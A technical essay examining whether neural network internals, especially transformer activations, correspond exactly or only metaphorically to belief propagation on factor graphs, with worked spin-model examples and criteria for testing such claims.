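# Neural network internals as probabilistic graphical models and belief propagation: where the correspondence is exact and where it is a metaphor

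## Factor graphs, belief propagation and neural networks

A probabilistic graphical model represents a joint probability distribution over many variables as a product of factors, each involving only a few of the variables. Belief propagation (BP) is an algorithm that computes the probabilities of each single variable in such a model by passing numbers between neighbouring parts of a graph. An artificial neural network, by contrast, is a function with many adjustable weights that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, ordinarily without using a graph of random variables.

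Researchers nevertheless often describe the inside of a neural network in terms of graphical models. They call its hidden activations (the numbers that the layers compute between input and output) beliefs, or messages passed along a factor graph. Some versions of that claim are theorems and others are closer to metaphors, and it is hard to tell which is which without exact definitions of both the neural network and the graphical model.

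### Factor graphs

Take N variables x₁, …, x_N, each with a finite number of possible values. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, write the joint distribution as

p(x) = (1/Z) · f_A(x_A) · f_B(x_B) · f_C(x_C) · …

Each factor f_a is a non-negative function of some subset x_a of the variables, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A factor need not be a probability, but it is larger for more compatible combinations of values. An observation that bears on one variable is also a factor, with that variable as its only argument.

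The factor graph is a drawing of this product. It has a circle for every variable, a square for every factor, and an edge wherever a variable is an argument of a factor. The small example that Yedidia and colleagues use has four variables and three factors:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (1/Z) · f_A(x₁, x₂) · f_B(x₂, x₃, x₄) · f_C(x₄)

The usual task is to find a marginal probability, the distribution of one variable when the others may take any value. The direct method sums p(x) over every setting of the other variables. For 100 binary variables, that means 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) terms for each value of the chosen variable.

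### The two sum-product updates

BP replaces the one enormous sum with many small ones. It uses two kinds of message, both of them lists with one number for each possible value of a single variable. The message from variable i to factor a is

n_{i→a}(x_i) = the product of m_{c→i}(x_i) over every factor c attached to i, except a

and the message from factor a to variable i is

m_{a→i}(x_i) = the sum, over all values of the factor's other variables, of f_a(x_a) times the product of their messages n_{j→a}(x_j)

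The sum and the product in the second rule give the method its other name, the sum-product algorithm. All messages usually start at 1, and the algorithm repeats the two updates until the messages stop changing. The belief at variable i, which is BP's estimate of its marginal probability, then multiplies everything that has arrived and rescales it to sum to one:

b_i(x_i) ∝ the product of m_{a→i}(x_i) over every factor a attached to i

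The most important word in these equations is "except" in the first rule, which means that a message leaves out whatever came from its recipient. Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, describes the message from X to Y roughly as the probability of each state of Y given the information that is available at X and not at Y. Without that exclusion, evidence sent along an edge would return to its sender and be counted again as if it were new. A belief, by contrast, includes the information from every neighbour. A variable with five neighbouring factors therefore has one belief but five different outgoing messages, and a system that stores only the belief can't compute the next step of BP unless it can also subtract each neighbour's contribution.

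### Why the algorithm is exact on trees

A tree is a graph without cycles, so only one path connects any two nodes. Cutting an edge splits the tree into two pieces, and the message along that edge summarises one piece completely.

The four-variable example is a tree, and the marginal of x₁ shows the mechanism. Factor C passes its values to x₄, which forwards them to factor B. Variable x₃ touches no other factor, so its message to B is simply 1. Factor B multiplies its own table by these messages and sums over x₃ and x₄, which leaves a function of x₂ alone. Factor A multiplies that function by its own table and sums over x₂. The result at x₁ is

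b₁(x₁) ∝ Σ_{x₂} f_A(x₁, x₂) · Σ_{x₃,x₄} f_B(x₂, x₃, x₄) · f_C(x₄)

which is the exact marginal with the sums pushed as far inward as they will go. Yedidia and colleagues accordingly describe BP on a tree as a form of dynamic programming, the technique of solving a large problem through stored answers to smaller ones. The messages settle after finitely many updates on any factor graph without cycles, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states in a formal proposition.

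### The forward algorithm is BP on a chain

The most important tree for language-like data is a chain. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observed tokens o₁, o₂, … produced by a changing hidden state z. The state at step t depends only on the previous state, through transition probabilities A(z′, z), and emits token o_t with probability B(z, o_t). The joint distribution is the product of the initial state distribution and all the transition and emission probabilities. The factor graph is therefore a chain of hidden states joined by transition factors, with one emission factor attached to each state.

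The standard way to track the hidden state is the forward algorithm. It starts from the initial distribution multiplied by B(z, o₁), and then repeats

α_t(z) = B(z, o_t) · Σ_{z′} A(z′, z) · α_{t−1}(z′)

This one line contains both BP updates. The sum over z′ is the message from the transition factor to z_t. Multiplying it by B(z, o_t) combines it with the message from the emission factor, and the product α_t is the message that z_t passes on to the next transition factor. Rescaled to sum to one, α_t is the posterior distribution over the hidden state given the tokens seen so far, known as the belief state. (If later tokens have also arrived, the full belief at z_t multiplies α_t by a second message coming back from the right, and the two passes together make up the forward-backward algorithm.)

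Suppose two hidden states are equally likely at the start. Each persists with probability 0.9, and each emits its own token with probability 0.8 and the other state's token with probability 0.2. After the first state's token appears once, the belief state is (0.8, 0.2). The transition step changes it to (0.74, 0.26), and seeing the same token again changes it to about (0.92, 0.08). If the third token is the second state's, the belief in the first state falls to about 0.56.

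### The binary formula and a worked example

When every variable has two values and every factor touches at most two variables, a message shrinks to a single number. Physicists write such variables as spins with values −1 and +1, and the joint distribution as

p(x) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij · x_i · x_j + Σ h_i · x_i )

The coupling J_ij is positive when two spins tend to agree and negative when they tend to differ. The field h_i tilts a single spin towards +1 or −1. Mooij and Kappen, in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, show that the BP update then takes the form

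u(i→j) = atanh( tanh J_ij · tanh( h_i + the sum of u(k→i) over the other neighbours k ≠ j ) )

The derivation uses a for the expression in the inner bracket. The unnormalised message to spin j is 2cosh(a + J) for the value +1 and 2cosh(a − J) for the value −1. Their difference divided by their sum is tanh a · tanh J, and atanh converts this back to a scale on which contributions add.

That scale is half the log-odds, where log-odds means log(p/(1−p)) for the probability p that the spin is +1. Products of messages have become sums, so the mean of a spin (the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1) is just

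mean of x_i = tanh( h_i + the sum of u(k→i) over all neighbours k )

In an example with two spins, J = 1, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, only spin 1 has evidence of its own, and it favours +1. Since tanh 1 = 0.762, the message from spin 1 to spin 2 is atanh(0.762 × 0.762) = atanh(0.580) = 0.66. The mean of spin 2 is therefore tanh(0.66) = 0.580, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79 for +1. Spin 2 has no field, and the rule excludes what came from spin 1, so the message back is atanh(0.762 × tanh 0) = 0. Spin 1 therefore keeps the mean it had alone, tanh 1 = 0.762. Summing over the four joint states gives the same two means.

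Without this exclusion, spin 2 would return its full state, including the 0.66. Spin 1 would then receive a message of 0.47, and its mean would rise to 0.90 although no new evidence had come in.

### What goes wrong on cycles

The exclusion rule stops evidence from returning directly along the edge it was sent on, but not by a longer route. As Weiss explains, in a triangle of variables A, B and C, B passes A's evidence to C, and C passes it to A on the next round. Nothing in the message identifies the evidence as A's own, so the update at A counts it again.

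Adding a third spin to the worked example shows the size of the effect. All three pairs have J = 1, and only spin 1 has a field, h₁ = 1. The other two spins therefore add no evidence, and the true mean of spin 1 is still 0.762. Loopy BP, which runs the same updates on a graph with cycles, converges to 0.950.

Weiss makes this precise with the unwrapped network, a larger graph without cycles built from repeated copies of the original nodes and their evidence. For any number of rounds of loopy BP, there is an unwrapped network on which ordinary BP produces the same messages. Loopy BP therefore computes exact answers to a different problem, and how good they are depends on how closely that problem resembles the original. For a single loop of binary variables, Weiss proves that loopy BP correctly identifies each variable's more probable value even though the probabilities are wrong, because the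 loop repeats all the evidence equally. The triangle fits that result, where the belief is far too strong but favors the correct value.

With several loops and strong couplings, even this can fail. Yedidia and colleagues consider four spins with no fields, where every pair has the same positive coupling J. By symmetry, each spin is +1 with probability exactly 0.5 for any J. This is BP's only symmetric solution while J is below (ln 3)/2, about 0.549. Above that value, the correct solution becomes unstable and two new stable solutions appear. In one, every spin is more likely to be +1, and in the other, every spin is more likely to be −1. At J = 1, the binary formula gives each spin a probability of about 0.996 of taking the value that the starting messages favoured.

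Mooij and Kappen prove a condition that rules such cases out. BP on a binary pairwise model converges to a single fixed point from any starting messages if (n − 1)·max tanh|J| < 1 at every variable, where n is the variable's number of neighbours and the maximum is over its edges. For the four spins, the condition is 2·tanh J < 1, which gives the same threshold of (ln 3)/2. The condition is not necessary in general, but it cannot be loosened on this graph.

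Sometimes the messages never converge. In *Stable Fixed Points of Loopy Belief Propagation Are Minima of the Bethe Free Energy*, Heskes gives a four-variable model with couplings as large as 3 in which the beliefs cycle indefinitely. Damping, which moves each message only part of the way to its new value, makes the cycle smoother but does not end it. Heskes describes such cases as very rare but finds them more often as the couplings grow.

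Loopy BP is still used to decode low-density parity-check codes, which correct transmission errors in Wi-Fi and 5G. *Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs* (Garcia Satorras and Welling, 2021) attributes its success there to sparse graphs with few and long cycles. When loops are short and dense, one remedy is generalised BP, which *Belief propagation for networks with loops* (2025) describes as computing correlations exactly inside small regions and passing messages between regions.

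### What a fixed point means

A fixed point of BP is a set of messages that the updates leave unchanged. A tree has one fixed point, and it gives the true marginals. On a graph with cycles, fixed points correspond to stationary points of the Bethe free energy, which physicists used long before BP was named.

The energy of a state is minus the sum of the logarithms of its factors. For any trial distribution b, the variational free energy is the average energy under b minus the entropy of b. It equals −ln Z plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from b to the true distribution p, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when b = p. Minimising the free energy over all b would therefore recover p exactly, but a general b has one entry for each joint state, which is too many to write down for large models.

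The Bethe free energy replaces b with local beliefs, b_a for the variables of each factor and b_i for each single variable.

F_Bethe = Σ_a Σ b_a · ln(b_a / f_a) − Σ_i (d_i − 1) · Σ b_i · ln b_i

Here d_i is the number of factors attached to variable i. The first term counts the variable d_i times, and the second removes the extra counts. The formula is exact on a tree and approximate on a graph with cycles. Even as an approximation, it represents dependencies between variables that mean-field inference ignores. Mean-field inference treats the variables as independent and updates each from its neighbours' current averages.

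Yedidia and colleagues prove that the fixed points of BP with strictly positive beliefs are exactly the interior stationary points of the Bethe free energy, subject to the constraint that neighbouring beliefs agree. A stationary point, where small permitted changes in the beliefs leave the free energy unchanged to first order, may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Heskes adds that all stable fixed points are local minima, but some minima are unstable under BP. The theorem covers only fixed points. BP does not lower the Bethe free energy at every step, and before convergence the beliefs usually violate the agreement constraints.

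Beliefs can also agree locally without coming from any joint distribution. In another example from Yedidia and colleagues, three binary variables form a triangle. BP converges to beliefs in which x₁ differs from x₂ with probability 0.2, x₁ differs from x₃ with probability 0.2, and x₂ differs from x₃ with probability 0.8. These pairwise beliefs agree on the variables they share. But in any joint distribution, x₂ and x₃ can differ only when one of them differs from x₁, so the probability that they differ is at most 0.4.

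### The parts of a neural network

The basic component of a neural network is the feed-forward layer. It takes a list of numbers x and computes φ(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of biases and φ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Each output, or unit, is therefore φ applied to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Common choices for φ are tanh, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A feed-forward network stacks these layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next.

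Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each position in a text. Each position holds one token (a word or a piece of a word). Attention moves information between positions. An attention head uses three learned weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, divided by a constant that keeps scores in a moderate range. Softmax exponentiates the scores for position i and rescales them to sum to one, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head's output at position i is the average of the values under these weights. In a model that predicts the next token, position i can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Each layer runs several heads in parallel.

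The second part of a transformer layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). A standard MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them. The first matrix expands the vector, often to four times its size, and the second returns it to its original size. The same MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

The residual stream is the vector at each position that connects these parts. It starts as a learned representation of the token, usually with information about the token's place in the text. Each attention block and MLP takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream, so after the last layer the stream is the sum of the starting vector and all the outputs added at that position. A final matrix turns this sum into one score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

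### Why the two look alike

On the log-odds scale, a BP update adds a variable's own field to the contributions from its neighbours, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. A unit in a feed-forward layer follows the same steps with its bias and weighted inputs. Both computations are repeated. Ten rounds of BP carry evidence up to ten links across a pairwise model, and a deep network applies one layer after another. In a transformer, attention collects a weighted sum from other positions and the residual stream accumulates additions, much as a variable's log-odds accumulate incoming messages.

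Graph neural networks, which run on a graph supplied with the input, are the neural networks that most closely resemble BP. In *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks*, Yoon, Liao and colleagues (2019) train a version in which a small network computes a vector for each edge from the states at its two ends. Each node sums the vectors it receives and updates its state through a second network, and the procedure runs for ten rounds. Researchers call these vectors messages, as in BP. Garcia Satorras and Welling point out that BP's messages follow from the definition of the graphical model, whereas a graph neural network has to learn its own from data.

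## What a precise correspondence has to state

The claim that a trained transformer runs belief propagation (BP) can be tested only if a researcher specifies a graph with its factors, a map from the network's activations to messages or beliefs, and a schedule that assigns BP updates to layers. These details are needed because almost any layered network resembles BP in some way.

### The formal statement

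Write h_ℓ for the activations after layer ℓ on a given input, and F for the next layer, which turns h_ℓ into h_{ℓ+1}. The map τ turns activations into a complete set of messages on the factor graph. B is the BP update that the schedule assigns to the layer, with the input entering as evidence factors. The correspondence holds on a set of inputs D with error ε if

‖ τ(F(h_ℓ)) − B(τ(h_ℓ)) ‖ ≤ ε for every input in D and every layer ℓ

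Running one layer and then mapping its activations to messages must give the same messages, to within ε, as mapping first and then running one BP step. The first activations must also map to BP's starting messages, and the network's output must be the final beliefs or a stated function of them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the same pattern to define what it means for any system to implement any algorithm. Their definition also covers interventions, which are deliberate changes to intermediate values. After an intervention, mapping and then running must still give the same result as running and then mapping. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on how the algorithm's variables are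 paired with parts of the network. A claim that a network runs BP therefore has to specify τ.

A precise correspondence also has to state the update B. *How the brain might work* (2017) describes BP, mean-field inference and even some forms of random sampling as message passing. These algorithms differ in how they combine incoming information and what they send on, so evidence that a network passes messages does not distinguish BP from the others.

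A precise correspondence has to state its error and its set of inputs numerically, because approximate matches are easy to find. In the earlier example of two spins with J = 1, BP gives spin 2 a mean of 0.580. An ordinary tanh unit that receives the mean of spin 1 with weight tanh J computes tanh(0.580) = 0.523, because it lacks the atanh in the BP formula. With J = 0.2, BP gives 0.150 and the unit gives 0.149. The unit therefore approximates BP well only when the coupling is weak.

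Small errors can also grow with depth. Suppose one BP step multiplies the difference between two sets of messages by at most a factor L, and each layer adds an error of at most ε. After T layers the error is at most ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)). With L = 0.5 the bound stays below 2ε at any depth, but with L = 2 it reaches 1,023ε after ten layers. For binary spins, Mooij and Kappen's convergence condition guarantees that L is below 1.

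The schedule matters most when the graph is a long chain. The forward algorithm updates one position after another, whereas a transformer layer updates all positions at once. If each layer of a 12-layer transformer moved messages by one link, evidence from the first token of a 100-token text would reach only token 13. The layers could instead merge neighbouring blocks of text, doubling the block length each time. But each block's summary would then be a table over the hidden states at its two ends, whereas a BP message is a function of one variable.

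### Conditions on the graph

A researcher must fix the graph before examining the activations. Otherwise they can draw a graph that fits whatever the network computes, and no result could count against the claim. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) derives the graph from the network's own attention and weights, and calls the proof that the two match "definitional". The graph is independent of the network when the researcher used it to generate the training data, as with a hidden Markov model. When nobody knows the graph, fitting it is legitimate if the fitted graph is then tested on new data. In *Inferring Inference*, Vasudeva Raju, Li and colleagues (2023) propose this for brain recordings. Their method estimates the graph, the message functions, how neural activity encodes the variables and how sensory observations enter the model. A correct model should then predict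 neural responses to new inputs.

The graph must also be the same for every input, unless the claim includes a rule for how it changes. In BP, the input changes the evidence factors but not the couplings, whereas a transformer's attention weights change with every text. A head that can attend only to the current and earlier positions has 4,950 free attention weights on a text of 100 tokens. If all of them count as edge strengths, each text has its own graph, and the result for one text implies nothing about the next. One acceptable rule would be to put an edge between each word and its grammatical parent, because a parser can find those edges without using the network's internals.

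Factors must be non-negative, since they multiply to give probabilities. If we read a weight matrix with rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) as a factor table, an incoming message of (0.2, 0.8) produces (−0.2, 0.7), which rescales to "probabilities" of −0.4 and 1.4. Negative weights are valid as couplings on the log-odds scale, because the factor exp(J·x_i·x_j) is positive whatever the sign of J. A claimed correspondence therefore has to state whether the weights are factor entries or couplings.

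A pairwise factor is a single table that BP uses in both directions, so an undirected model of binary spins needs J_ij = J_ji. Attention scores lack this symmetry because swapping two positions also swaps which one supplies the query and which the key. If J_ij and J_ji differ, the couplings don't define a joint distribution of this form, so there are no marginal probabilities for the supposed beliefs to estimate.

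This requirement also applies to directed models. The transition table of a hidden Markov model is usually not symmetric, but messages in both directions use the same table, with the rightward message summing over the earlier state and the leftward message summing over the later one. A transformer that predicts the next token sends nothing to earlier positions, so with one hidden state per position, it could match the forward algorithm but not the leftward pass.

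### Conditions on the updates and the map

As the two-spin example showed, each message must exclude the recipient's own contribution so that it isn't counted twice. The procedure Coppola calls BP instead copies each neighbour's whole belief. This is harmless where evidence travels only one way, but it causes double counting where two variables are each other's neighbours.

Excluding the reverse message also affects what a network has to store. Yoon and colleagues build one graph neural network with a node for each message, so a pairwise model with 20 edges needs 40 nodes, and the equations explicitly leave out the reverse message. Their other version has one node per variable, but each message depends on the recipient's state as well as the sender's, so the network could learn to subtract the reverse message. An attention head is more limited, because position j sends the same value vector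 to every position that attends to it, and only the attention weight differs.

The residual stream causes a related problem, because a transformer layer adds its output to what is already there, whereas BP replaces the old message on an edge when a new one arrives. If a message of 0.66 arrives at spin 2 in two successive layers and the stream keeps both, the spin's mean rises from 0.58 to 0.87. To run repeated rounds of BP, a transformer would have to add only the change in each message or cancel the old one.

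BP uses the same factors in every round, whereas each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. If each layer corresponds to a round on a different graph, no single joint distribution underlies the whole computation, and the theorems about fixed points and the Bethe free energy do not apply. Different weights are acceptable when the schedule gives each layer a different part of one graph, such as one level of a tree, but a claim of correspondence must then specify in advance which factors belong to which layer. Vasudeva Raju and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about identifying an algorithm from activity. Their method can recover message functions only if all parts of the graph share them, and even then only up to a joint transformation of the functions and the couplings. Without that sharing, too many combinations of graph and algorithm fit the same data.

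Finally, τ must be too simple to do the inference itself. If the activations at layer ℓ preserve the input, a sufficiently powerful map could recover the input and then run ℓ rounds of BP on its own. It would satisfy the layer equation with no error, even for a network with random weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for unrestricted maps.

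The usual remedy is to choose a small class of maps in advance, most often linear ones. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. A search over groups of individual units did not find those intermediate answers, but rotating the hidden layer's coordinates revealed them. Because a rotation only rearranges information already in the layer, it can't run several rounds of inference.

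Even with a linear map, the researcher must state whether it maps to probabilities or to log-odds. These are different hypotheses because the two scales are not linearly related. Log-odds of 0, 2 and 4 are evenly spaced, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98.

### Five grades of claim

Few published results meet all these conditions, and many do not try to. They make weaker claims, which are worth keeping apart:

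| Grade | Claim |
|---|---|
| Relabelling | The network's computation matches a graph that someone wrote down to match it |
| Existence construction | Some setting of the weights makes the architecture run BP |
| Output agreement | A trained network's predictions match the exact posterior |
| Readable beliefs | A small model, called a readout or probe, can predict the beliefs from hidden activations |
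| Mechanism match | The network's intermediate steps map onto BP's steps, and changing one changes the other as predicted |

A relabelling holds for every network of the given type, including one with random weights, so it gives no reason to expect accurate predictions. It may still be useful if it lets someone apply a method from graphical models to the network.

An existence construction shows what an architecture can do. Coppola also gives one, with explicit weights for a transformer. When a set of beliefs is encoded as tokens and the transformer runs once, the decoded output equals the result of one round of his procedure. Training may arrive at quite different weights. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts two networks that compare pairs, one with hand-set weights that implement the obvious algorithm and one that learned the task. Inspecting the learned weights gives no indication of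 whether the second network uses the same algorithm. An impossibility proof would be more informative about trained networks, since it would apply to all of them.

A network whose outputs match BP's may not be running BP. On a tree, BP gives the same marginals as a sum over all joint states, or as a stored table of correct answers. On a graph with cycles, reproducing BP's characteristic errors would be better evidence that a network runs BP than matching the exact posterior, which can be evidence against it. On the earlier triangle of spins, for example, loopy BP gives a mean of 0.950, so a network that outputs the true mean of 0.762 is doing something else. Yoon and colleagues trained their networks on graphs of nine variables and tested them on graphs of sixteen. On most graphs with several loops, the networks came closer to the true marginals than BP did, sometimes by more than a factor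 of ten.

A readable belief doesn't guarantee accurate outputs, because later layers may not use it. A network can also predict the next token perfectly without keeping a full belief state in its last layer, because it can go back to the earlier tokens when a later prediction needs them. Geiger and colleagues list three requirements for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. A successful readout establishes only the first. It doesn't show how the network arrived at the belief, nor does it identify messages, which are distinct from beliefs.

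A mechanism match has to predict what happens when someone changes a message. For three spins in a row, with J = 1 on both links and a field of 1 on the first spin only, BP gives means of 0.762, 0.580 and 0.442. Reversing the sign of the message from spin 1 to spin 2 should change the means of spins 2 and 3 to −0.580 and −0.442, and leave spin 1 at 0.762 because of the exclusion rule. If the researcher makes the corresponding change in the network and spin 1 also moves, the network is not running BP under that map.

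Even passing such a test is not conclusive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an added unit that records the subject's grammatical gender but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this unit with a separate direction in the activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Interventions through the map then make gender appear to determine the verb's number, although the model never uses gender for this. In experiments on pretrained models, they found such false matches in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

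A mechanism match implies much of the rest. The trained weights are themselves an existence construction for the stated inputs, and τ makes the messages readable. The outputs agree with BP's beliefs, but with the exact posterior only where BP is exact. None of the weaker grades implies a mechanism match, nor does output agreement combined with readable beliefs. Researchers have often treated such weaker evidence as if it established a mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how networks compute internally, describes confusing hypotheses with conclusions as commonplace in the field.

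### Beliefs about data and beliefs about weights

A different line of research also combines neural networks, factor graphs and BP. A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as random variables and keeps a probability distribution over them, where an ordinary network has one fixed number for each. The posterior is

p(weights | training data) ∝ p(weights) · the product of p(y_i | x_i, weights) over the training examples

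This is a product of factors, so it has a factor graph. In *Approximate Message Passing for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sommerfeld, Helms and Herbrich (2025) draw a copy of the network for each training example and connect the copies through their shared weights. The exact messages are too complicated to store, so they approximate them with Gaussian distributions, each described by two numbers. Passing these messages back and forth along the graph trains the network. They trained an image classifier with roughly 890,000 parameters this way and found it competitive with standard training methods.

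In that work, the correspondence with a factor graph is exact by design, although the inference is approximate. The training program passes the messages, mainly to estimate the weights, so the work is not evidence that an ordinary network runs BP when it processes an input. The graph also includes activations as variables, because uncertain weights make the activations uncertain.

A belief about a weight, such as "this weight is probably between 0.2 and 0.4", is based on the training data, while a belief about the data, such as "this text is probably in French", is based on the tokens read so far. A transformer with fixed weights could encode the second kind of belief in its activations without representing any uncertainty about its weights.

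Double counting is a problem in both settings. Sommerfeld and colleagues explain that some earlier methods for training by message passing treated the same examples as new data on every pass, which made the estimates of the networks' weights overconfident.

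## Derivations from unit equations: belief propagation and mean field compared

The equation of an ordinary network unit can be derived from probability theory, without reference to training, when the unit's inputs are observed evidence about one hidden cause. When the inputs are uncertain, the same equation is the one used in mean-field inference, and it agrees with belief propagation (BP) only if the connections are weak.

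### A sigmoid unit as an exact posterior

Suppose a hypothesis H is either true or false, and n inputs x₁, …, x_n, each 0 or 1, bear on it. The inputs are conditionally independent given H if their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, both when H is true and when it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds of H after the inputs = log-odds of H before + Σ_j log( P(x_j | H) / P(x_j | not H) )

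In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls each term in this sum the weight of evidence that the input provides for H. He credits the idea to Alan Turing, who used it for codebreaking in the Second World War. Turing's unit was the ban, a factor of ten in the odds. Good thought a tenth of a ban was about the smallest change human judgement can perceive.

One of Good's examples is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die as from the fair one, so it adds log 2 = 0.693 to the log-odds of loading. Any other result is 4/5 as likely from the loaded die, so it adds log 0.8 = −0.223. If the two possibilities start equally likely and ten throws include four sixes, the log-odds are 4 × 0.693 − 6 × 0.223 = 1.43, which gives a probability of 0.81 that the die is loaded.

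A sigmoid unit can do this sum. Write p_j for the probability that x_j = 1 when H is true, and q_j for the same probability when H is false. The unit needs the weights and bias

w_j = log(p_j / q_j) − log( (1 − p_j) / (1 − q_j) )

b = log-odds of H before + Σ_j log( (1 − p_j) / (1 − q_j) )

Its total input is then the log-odds of H, which the sigmoid converts into a probability. For the die, every weight is 0.693 + 0.223 = 0.916, and each throw lowers the bias by 0.223.

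The softmax function does the same for more than two hypotheses, as McClelland (2013) explains in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*. In his example, the letters T, U and I differ in three line segments, and a reader misreads each segment with probability 0.05. The input has a bar at the top but no vertical line and no bar at the bottom. This input matches T on two segments, and U and I on one each. If the three letters are equally likely beforehand, the probability of T is 0.905.

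The factor graph for such a problem has H in the centre and one factor for each input. It is a tree, so BP is exact on it and finishes in one step. Apart from a constant that the bias absorbs, each weighted input is one BP message.

The match fails when inputs are correlated. McClelland mentions a process that usually gets every segment right but occasionally gets all of them wrong at once. If it gets them all wrong 5% of the time, and the only candidates are T and U, which differ on all three segments, then an input that looks exactly like a T favours T by 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. A unit that treats the segments as independent multiplies three factors of 19 and outputs 0.9999. McClelland suggests treating highly correlated inputs as a single piece of evidence.

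Different weights would fix that example, but not every example. For example, two inputs might be equal whenever H is true and different whenever it is false, with each being 1 half the time in both cases. Neither input alone gives any evidence about H, but together they determine it, and no single sigmoid unit can compute H from them. When inputs are correlated, a sigmoid unit still has the right form only if the log-odds remain a weighted sum of the inputs. This happens, for instance, when the inputs have the same pairwise couplings whether H is true or false, although the correct weights may then differ from the separate weights of evidence.

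### Uncertain inputs

Most units in a deep network receive the outputs of other units, and these outputs are closer to estimates than to observations. The difference is easy to see in spin notation, where a sigmoid unit for a probability becomes a tanh unit for a mean, with half the log-odds as its input.

If spin 1 is observed, its BP message to spin 2 is atanh(tanh(J)·x₁), which equals J·x₁ because x₁ is +1 or −1. A tanh unit with weight J adds this same term to its input, so it introduces no error. If spin 1 is uncertain with mean m₁, BP sends atanh(tanh(J)·m₁), but the unit still adds J·m₁.

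In the earlier example of two spins with J = 1, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, spin 1 has mean 0.762. One feed-forward pass gives spin 2 a mean of tanh(0.762) = 0.642, whereas BP gives the exact value of 0.580. (The unit in the previous section used tanh J as its weight, which gave 0.523.) The exact value is the average of spin 2's mean over the two states of spin 1. That mean is 0.762 if spin 1 is +1, which has probability 0.881, and −0.762 if spin 1 is −1, which has probability 0.119. The feed-forward unit averages over spin 1 before applying tanh, which overstates the evidence.

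The error shrinks with the cube of J. At J = 0.1, BP gives 0.0759 and the single pass gives 0.0760.

### Mean-field inference as a recurrent network

A Boltzmann machine is a network of binary units with symmetric connections, and its joint distribution is given by the pairwise formula used for spins. The units switch at random. When unit i updates, the others have definite values, so its mean given those values is exactly tanh(h_i + Σ J_ij·x_j). As updates continue, the fraction of time each unit spends at +1 approaches its true marginal probability, but this can take very many updates.

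Mean-field inference replaces the random values with averages:

m_i = tanh( h_i + Σ_j J_ij·m_j )

The equation also follows from the variational free energy. If the trial distribution treats the spins as independent, its free energy is

F(m) = − Σ_i h_i·m_i − Σ_{i<j} J_ij·m_i·m_j − Σ_i S(m_i)

where S(m) is the entropy of one spin with mean m. The slope of S is −atanh m, so setting the slope of F to zero gives atanh m_i = h_i + Σ J_ij·m_j, which is the update above. Updating one spin at a time never raises F. Updating them all at once can fail to settle. Two spins with J = −2, no fields and equal starting means of 0.9 reverse their signs together in every round.

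The mean-field equation is the equation of an ordinary recurrent unit, meaning one in a network whose outputs feed back into it. The couplings are the weights, the fields are the biases and the means are the activations. Belief propagation instead applies a separate nonlinearity to the signal on each connection before adding the signals up, and each message leaves out the recipient's own contribution. For 1,000 fully connected units, it needs 999,000 messages, whereas mean-field inference needs 1,000 means.

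The missing exclusion rule affects the result as soon as spin 2 in the example can send a signal back to spin 1. The means start at 0.762 for spin 1 and 0.642 for spin 2. The next updates raise them to 0.928 and 0.730, and they settle at 0.940 and 0.735. The probability that spin 1 is +1 rises from 0.88 to 0.97 only because spin 2 returns spin 1's own evidence to it.

Psychologists argued for years over whether a two-way flow of information, such as between letters and words during reading, necessarily distorts inference. It does in the mean-field example, but McClelland points to two procedures that avoid the distortion. One computes the posteriors exactly, using an approach like the one Judea Pearl set out when he developed BP, and the other takes random samples, as a Boltzmann machine does.

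### From BP to mean field through weak couplings

BP turns into mean-field inference in two stages as the couplings weaken. Roudi, Aurell and Hertz (2009), in *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models*, give the derivation. Write a_j for the total input to spin j under BP, so that m_j = tanh a_j. The message from j to i excludes what came from i:

u(j→i) = atanh( tanh J_ij · tanh( a_j − u(i→j) ) )

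When J_ij is small, the outer functions hardly matter and the message is close to J_ij·tanh(a_j − u(i→j)), with an error of order J³. The message that came from i is itself about J_ij·m_i. Since tanh has slope 1 − m_j² at a_j, removing that message changes the mean of spin j by about J_ij·m_i·(1 − m_j²). Adding up all the messages at spin i gives

m_i = tanh( h_i + Σ_j J_ij·m_j − Σ_j J_ij²·m_i·(1 − m_j²) )

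This is the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer (TAP) equation. Its last sum, the Onsager reaction term, subtracts an estimate of how much of the incoming signal is spin i's own influence coming back. Dropping that sum leaves the mean-field equation.

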